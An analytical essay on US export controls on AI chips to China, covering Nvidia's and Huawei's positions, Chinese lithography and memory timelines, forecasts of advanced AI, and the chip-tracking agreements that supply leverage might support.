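Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, was the most prominent critic of the chip controls. In May 2025 he called them a failure and said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from almost 95 per cent to 50 per cent in four years. In April 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that giving up China was "a disservice to our country".

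The best argument for Huang's view is about software. Programmers who learn Nvidia's CUDA write code that runs best on Nvidia chips, which gives other programmers a reason to use it too. Each year of sales makes switching harder, and revenue from China pays for research that keeps Nvidia ahead. A ban forces Chinese programmers to improve Huawei's software, which Huawei can then offer to other countries. DeepSeek tried to train R2 on Huawei's chips but went back to Nvidia, which shows how hard it still was to switch in 2025.

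Huang also had a lot of money at stake. China accounted for $17 billion of Nvidia's revenue, or 13 per cent, in the year to January 2025. The investment bank Jefferies expects the rule on remote access to cost Nvidia another $44 billion to $62 billion of data-centre revenue next year, although Kress says demand from other customers will make up for it. Huang's argument may still be right, but the fall in Nvidia's market share is weaker evidence for it than he suggested, because a company forbidden to sell its best products will lose share even if its competitors do not improve.

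Defenders of the controls reply that leniency would achieve nothing, because Beijing will not change its mind. Allen argues that if the United States offered to sell China nuclear submarines, China would buy them, take them apart and keep funding its own. The comparison is useful but unfair to Huang's side, because navies do not choose submarines the way internet companies choose chips, and private companies' preference for foreign chips had kept Chinese designers small.

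A better argument for the defenders is that Huawei already sells every AI chip it can make, so it does not lose a sale when a Chinese company buys an H200. The purchase adds to China's computing power now and does little to weaken its chip industry. For the same reason, banning the H200 increases demand for Huawei's chips but does not give Huawei more memory to make them. A ban may let Huawei charge more and invest the profit, but as long as tools and memory limit production, neither selling Nvidia chips nor banning them can change China's chip output very quickly.

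Beijing keeps out chips that its companies badly need. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Technopolis News that it does so to build demand for China's own chip industry. A company without Nvidia chips has to adapt its software to Huawei's, and will be more willing to buy them when Huawei can make more. That future demand gives investors more reason to pay for new factories.

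Beijing's refusals may have been a response to earlier US export controls. From 2006 to 2018 it had plans for self-sufficiency but let Nvidia and foreign toolmakers take most of the market. It began turning away good foreign chips only after Washington had cut off ZTE and Huawei and banned sales of the best AI chips to China. But Beijing might have protected its chip designers anyway, once it had some worth protecting. Before about 2019 there were hardly any Chinese AI chips for an import ban to help.

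Electric car batteries support the second reading. From 2016 to 2019, Beijing in effect limited its electric car subsidies to models with batteries from an approved list of makers, which left out the leading South Korean and Japanese firms. Nobody was threatening to cut off China's battery supply, but Beijing wanted Chinese companies to win the market, and they did.

Without American export controls, Beijing would most likely still have restricted foreign AI chips, but later and more cautiously. South Korean batteries were somewhat better than Chinese ones, but the chips in Hong Kong were far better than anything most Chinese developers could get in quantity at home. Accepting such a large loss makes more sense if a government expects the supply to stop. Someone who thinks Chinese leaders care more about controlling AI than about its cost could reasonably put less weight on the American controls.

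The offers of 2025 and 2026 can't settle how far export controls caused China's chip drive, because neither resembled steady supply. In 19 months Washington stopped sales of the H20, allowed them again, allowed sales of a better chip and restricted rentals abroad, and then Nvidia stopped shipping the better chip. Beijing refused most of an older generation of chips from a supplier that might withdraw them at any time. It might have responded differently to the newest chips from a supplier it trusted to keep selling them.

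## How long the AI chip chokepoints may last

China will probably not make chips in volume on its own EUV machines before the late 2030s. For at least the next two years, its AI chips will probably provide only a few per cent as much computing power as Nvidia's. These chokepoints should last beyond the earliest dates forecast for AI that can replace human AI researchers, but they may not last until the later ones. Who has chips in 2027 matters most to a supplier if the early forecasts are right, but if the later ones are right, it matters more whether denial is helping China build the machines it will use in 2040.

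### Lithography machines

The most detailed public forecast is AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, from June 2026. The group, best known for its scenarios of AI development, used ASML's history to estimate how long China might take. It did this in two ways. The first was to count the years from the start of an industry's work on a technology. EUV took 23 years, from a research consortium in 1997 to TSMC's first 5-nanometre production in 2020. The second was to match China's best machine to an old ASML one. China's 2025 EUV prototype resembles the demonstration machines that ASML shipped between 2006 and 2008, 12 to 14 years before TSMC's 5-nanometre chips.

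| Machine and method | Time the leaders took | Chinese starting point | Forecast for large-scale use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion (7-nanometre chips), by industry | 27–30 years | 2002 or 2011 | 2032–2038 |
| Immersion (7-nanometre chips), by machine | 8–11 years | 2025 prototype | 2033–2036 |
| EUV (5-nanometre chips), by industry | 23 years | 2015 or 2021 | 2038–2044 |
| EUV (5-nanometre chips), by machine | 12–14 years | 2025 prototype | 2037–2039 |

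These dates are a starting point, because they are based on only one company. China could be faster because it knows which approaches worked. For example, ASML tried xenon in its light source before settling on tin, and China can skip that step. It also has former ASML employees, second-hand ASML parts and a government willing to pay. But its suppliers are much less experienced than ASML's were, and Chinese firms make less than 1 per cent of the light-sensitive chemicals that even the older deep ultraviolet machines need. The group does not quantify these adjustments. It advocates an international agreement that depends on tracking chips, so it has some reason to hope that the chokepoint lasts.

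Most of the disagreement with other forecasts is about what counts as success. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Builds EUV Prototype Using Older ASML Components, Eyes 2028 Chipmaking* (2025), citing Reuters, says the Chinese government wants working chips from its prototype by 2028, while people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. In March 2026 the chip analyst Dylan Patel predicted "pre-commercial" Chinese EUV machines by 2030. ASML had pre-commercial EUV machines from 2006 to 2019, so even if all these forecasts are right, volume production could still be a decade further off.

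In 2024 ASML's chief executive suggested that China was 10 to 15 years behind, an estimate that would also reassure the company's investors. Ahn Jin-ho, a South Korean professor who specialises in EUV and has no reported shareholding in ASML, reached a similar view. In The Star's *China's EUV goals not likely this decade* (2026), he accepts that China could demonstrate a machine but thinks high-volume manufacturing is unlikely within ten years.

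In October 2026 the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex unveiled a 15-watt EUV light source and said that 90 per cent of its components were Chinese. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, puts mass production three to five years away. ASML's first high-volume machines used light sources of about 250 watts, and the light source is only one part of a machine with more than 100,000 components. The company has a commercial interest in its claims, and Kim Hyung-joon, an emeritus professor quoted by Jo (2026) in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, points out that state-backed projects are under pressure to show results and that publicity helps them raise money.

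### Memory, factories and computing power

Forecasts for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) depend heavily on how much the forecaster trusts company plans. *Escape Velocity*, by the technology consultancy Futurum, puts China one generation behind. It forecasts that CXMT will ship the equivalent of SK Hynix's 2024 memory in 2026 and the next generation in 2027. The 2026 forecast already looks too optimistic, since reportedly no Chinese maker was producing HBM in volume by late November.

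Epoch AI expects Chinese output of HBM to grow fast, reducing Nvidia's lead in usable HBM to 11-fold by 2028. But it also expects Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte to rise to 9-fold. The computing power of the chips Huawei can make with Chinese HBM would therefore rise from 0.5 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 to only 1 per cent in 2028. If Huawei also smuggled in ten times as much memory as it could get at home, it would reach about 11 per cent.

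Chinese factories will probably be able to expand. SemiAnalysis forecasts that SMIC will be able to process 80,000 advanced wafers a month in 2027, up from 60,000 in 2026. But that growth depends on immersion lithography machines that the Dutch government can stop ASML from selling. The targets that a group of Chinese academics and executives proposed for the five-year plan ending in 2030 are more revealing. The group, which included people from the toolmaker Naura and the memory maker YMTC, called for stable 14-nanometre production and a trial 7-nanometre line, both on Chinese equipment. The 7-nanometre target is modest, given that the group's members would benefit from more state money and so had reason to promise more.

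McGuire forecast in December 2025 that Huawei's total output of computing power would fall from about 5 per cent of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2 per cent in 2027, because Nvidia was improving faster. He helped to run technology policy in the Biden White House and is defending a policy he worked on. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had a commercial interest in selling chips, said China was "nanoseconds behind", according to ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*. The output figures support McGuire's view over Huang's.

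Forecasts from banks and brokers sound far better for China. Forkast reports that Bernstein expects Chinese makers' share of the home market to reach 55 per cent in 2027, and supply to exceed demand in 2028. Wccftech's *Huawei Is The Biggest Winner In China's AI Market After NVIDIA Pullout* cites a Morgan Stanley forecast of an 86 per cent share in 2030. These firms advise investors, who want to know which companies will get the revenue. Domestic makers can have a high market share even if the country has few chips. Suppose a country imports nine million chips and makes one million, then stops importing and doubles its own output. Its makers' share rises from 10 to 100 per cent, but the country gets a fifth as many chips as before.

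When Huawei might match Nvidia's yearly output of computing power depends heavily on how fast each company's output grows. In 2026, Nvidia's output is 26 times Huawei's. If Nvidia's output doubles every year and Huawei's triples, Huawei catches up in about 2034. If Huawei's output grows 2.5-fold a year, Huawei catches up in about 2041, and if it only doubles, Huawei never does. Nobody knows Huawei's growth rate for the next decade well enough to choose between these scenarios.

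### How earlier forecasts turned out

People have underestimated what China could make with foreign chipmaking machines. In 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre chip from SMIC, and the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, told Congress there was no evidence that China could make such chips at scale. By the end of 2025 SMIC had capacity for an estimated 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres and below. Sceptics had some reason to expect this, because TSMC had made 7-nanometre chips on immersion machines in 2018 and SMIC owned the same kind of machine. The US Commerce Department's forecast of Chinese AI chip output in 2025 was also far too low.

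Forecasts that China would soon replace foreign chipmaking machines have been too optimistic. In 2002 the state assigned SMEE, a new company in Shanghai, to build a deep ultraviolet machine. The effort fell well short, and the government launched another in 2008. SMEE had a prototype by 2011 but has sold hardly any machines. The best-known goal of Made in China 2025 was to meet 70 per cent of the country's chip demand at home by 2025. Even in AI chips, Chinese makers supplied only 41 per cent of the cards shipped in China that year, and many of those cards contained foreign dies or memory.

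The plan's deadline for an immersion machine was also 2025, and China missed it by less than one might have expected. According to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), the state-owned company Aishengna has begun production, with about five machines planned for 2026 and 20 for 2027. ASML makes 130 a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. The Chinese machines still need testing, and analysts at JP Morgan cautioned that a handful of machines is not reliable high-volume manufacturing.

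This news is less of an embarrassment for the AI Futures Project, which had published its forecast a month earlier, than ChinaTechNews suggested in *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026). The forecast was for large-scale 7-nanometre production on Chinese machines, and already allowed for a first commercial machine in 2027, comparable to one that ASML shipped in 2009. If Aishengna's machine is that good, China is about a year ahead of the forecast. ASML needed another six to nine years to reach large-scale 7-nanometre production. At ASML's pace, China would get there between 2032 and 2035.

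Forecasts can also go wrong by extending a trend carelessly. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* suggested that Chinese chips might match Western ones in memory bandwidth as soon as the next generation, but Huawei's next chip had half the bandwidth of Nvidia's B300. The bandwidth of Chinese chips had been growing by 24 per cent a year, and that of other countries' chips by 13 per cent. At those rates, a twofold gap takes about seven years to close.

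This is a small set of forecasts, and someone could pick others. Still, the pattern is a reason to expect SMIC to make more and better chips with its imported machines than sceptics predict, and to discount promises of a Chinese EUV machine in the next few years.

### Delay, detection and bargaining

Supplier leverage will not run out on a single date, because a supplier may want to use it for different things.

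A supplier can delay a rival only if the rival has less computing power than its goal requires. If the goal is to match the leader's current model, the delay may be short. At the rates of improvement that Barnett cites, a country with a 26th of the leader's computing power could match today's best model in ten months to three years. But if the goal is to keep up with a leader that is also improving, the shortage could hold the rival back for as long as the gap in computing power lasts.

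Detecting large AI projects is a different problem because it requires knowing where the chips are. Foreign suppliers can no longer track China's chips through their own sales. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations. A thousand H100s running at half their top 8-bit speed would reach that limit in about 12 days, and Huawei makes the equivalent of a thousand H100s every ten hours. The proposal could still work because China would join it and let inspectors track chips as they leave the factory. Detection depends much more on how few factories can make AI chips than on who owns them, so it could still work even if China made all its own chips, provided China cooperated.

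Bargaining leverage depends on what the buyer would give up for access. Leverage over China has probably already faded for older chips, since Beijing has rejected most of them, but it may be considerable for lithography machines and their maintenance. Leverage over a Gulf state that wants the best AI chips could last until Huawei has enough to export. Bargaining leverage also shrinks before the buyer becomes independent, because a later deal offers fewer years of access. If access is worth $10 billion a year and the buyer expects to need it until 2036, a deal in 2027 offers nine years of access, worth $90 billion, while the same deal in 2032 offers four years, worth $40 billion.

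### If AI arrives in 2027 or 2040

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent. Their main evidence is an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic is progressing at about twice its historical rate, mostly thanks to AI. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, accepts that AI could speed up its own development in a feedback loop, but doubts that the evidence justifies much confidence that it will. In a discussion with one of Lifland's co-authors, Daniel Kokotajlo, published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation.

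If the 2027 forecast is right, every chokepoint described here will still be in place when it matters. China will have perhaps two dozen of its own immersion machines and no EUV production. A company that uses AI systems as researchers can run only as many as its chips allow, so a country with five times as much computing power could run about five times as many. The United States had roughly that lead over China in late 2025, with about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing power to China's 15 per cent, according to *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025). A few years of delay could decide who controls the technology, or give governments time to make it safe. Even if denial led China to develop its own lithography industry sooner, in 2036, that would be too late to affect either outcome.

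If full automation arrives in 2040, the same denial could look like a mistake. Suppose it brings China's chip independence forward from 2042 to 2036. The supplier would have used its leverage when AI was less important and would have none left when AI could do every job. If sales had continued, China would still depend on imports in 2040.

Whether denial is justified depends on how likely the early case is and how much is at stake in each case. If denial gains as much in the early case as it loses in the late one, a supplier should choose it when the early case is more likely than not. Kokotajlo puts the chance of AI better than any human expert before 2029 above 50 per cent, and Erdil puts it at around 20 per cent. On Erdil's figure, the gain would have to be more than four times the loss to justify denial.

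Both sides of this calculation are uncertain. Lifland and colleagues changed their forecast sharply in less than three months, and they could change it back. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given the speed-up they now infer less than a 4 per cent chance. There may also be no loss in the late case, because nobody has shown that controls on chipmaking tools hasten Chinese independence.

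How long the chokepoints last also depends on when advanced AI arrives. EUV machines run on millions of lines of code, and AI could write much of it, improve simulations and get more out of each experiment. If AI can do most research by 2028, China might build an EUV machine much faster than ASML did, although it would still have to test the machine on real wafers. ASML's history is therefore a better guide to China's timeline if AI progress is slow.

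### Deny now, sell inferior chips, or bargain

Denial makes most sense for a supplier that expects powerful AI soon and has a plan for the time it gains. The American think tank IFP wants Congress to tighten controls on chips and chipmaking tools, to give the United States more time and leverage to manage the risks of automated AI research. A rival cannot use chips in 2027 that it was denied in 2026, however its own industry develops later. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the recipe for training a powerful AI, and perhaps the finished model. If they are right, chips would matter even more, because China would still need them to run many copies.

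The case against technology denial is strongest for lithography. AI Futures Project stresses that toolmakers improve their machines by working with chipmakers on real production, and a TSMC director described ASML and TSMC as "one team". Chinese chipmakers have mostly refused to do this with Chinese lithography machines because ASML's machines gave them better results. Banning ASML's immersion machines would remove the competitor that has kept Chinese machines out of factories. Denial also makes cooperation harder. Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about timing, but according to Dwarkesh Patel's summary, both think the United States should stop antagonising China if it is going to need a treaty.

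Selling a buyer somewhat inferior chips is meant to keep its domestic chipmakers small while withholding the best chips. To work, the chips on offer must still be better than the buyer's own. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, calculate that loosening American rules could shrink the gap between the best restricted chip and the best freely sold one from 23.6-fold to 3.54-fold. They also find that Nvidia's top 16-bit performance doubles every 1.43 years. At that pace, the wider gap equals about six and a half years of progress and the narrower one about two and a half. Huawei is about four years behind, so a buyer that could get enough Huawei chips would be tempted by the freely sold chips only if the gap were the narrower one.

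The drawback of selling chips to undercut a country's own chipmakers is the computing power the country gains. McGuire estimates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically in a year until 2028 or 2029. The sales might not weaken Huawei either, because Beijing limits imports and Huawei already sells all the chips it can make. The policy is therefore probably no longer useful towards China. It could still work in countries such as Malaysia, whose governments are not protecting a domestic chip industry from Nvidia and might otherwise become Huawei's first large foreign customers.

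Of these options, only trading access for an agreement, as in Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, uses leverage to get something lasting. Both timelines favour starting soon. If powerful AI is a year away, governments need limits before it arrives, and if it is 14 years away, the offer loses value while they wait. They could begin with simple verification methods, such as having inspectors count the chips in a data centre, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out is already possible. Chips that report their own location would come later.

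Beijing may not want such a bargain, though, since it has been refusing chips that came with no such conditions. It might want lithography machines, but those would help China end its dependence. It would also have to believe that Washington would keep supplying it, which is difficult after the reversals of 2025 and 2026. And if Washington withholds chips now in the hope of trading them later, it must be willing to resume sales, because withholding them gives China no reason to negotiate if it concludes that the ban is permanent.

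### Agreements after the chokepoints

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes Plan A, an agreement between the United States and China that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a summary of the plan, reports that the agreement would track 98.5 per cent of chips and assumes that anyone would need about ten years to build up computing power that inspectors could not track. An untracked 1.5 per cent of the computing power that Nvidia will make in 2026 would equal 345,000 H100s, more than eight times what Meituan used to train its model.

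Once several countries can make AI chips with their own tools, a ban on sales cannot force any of them to stay in an agreement. Inspectors would have to find secret factories and data centres by other means. Ansari thinks power consumption can already be used to spot large sites, and infrared images can reveal the heat from undeclared ones. But power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from a climate simulation, and no published study shows how often it would raise false alarms. Inspectors would also have to rely on informants and intelligence agencies to find what these methods miss.

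Detecting a violation is also useful only if members care about the consequences. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that monitoring can establish whether a state has broken its promises but cannot give it a reason to keep them as technology, leaders and relative power change. This is a good objection to any agreement that relies on chip supply for enforcement, but it is less damaging to one whose members fear uncontrolled AI more than they want to get ahead. Similarly, fear of an arms race with their neighbours has probably helped to keep states in the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

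Chip supply could still help such an agreement begin. While production is concentrated, governments can make inspection a condition of sale, place inspectors in the few factories that matter, including SMIC's and CXMT's, and record where existing chips are. A country that later learned to make its own chips would already have inspectors on its territory and would have to expel them openly to escape inspection. That would alert the other members, but to respond they would need sanctions, a credible threat to resume their own AI development, or force.
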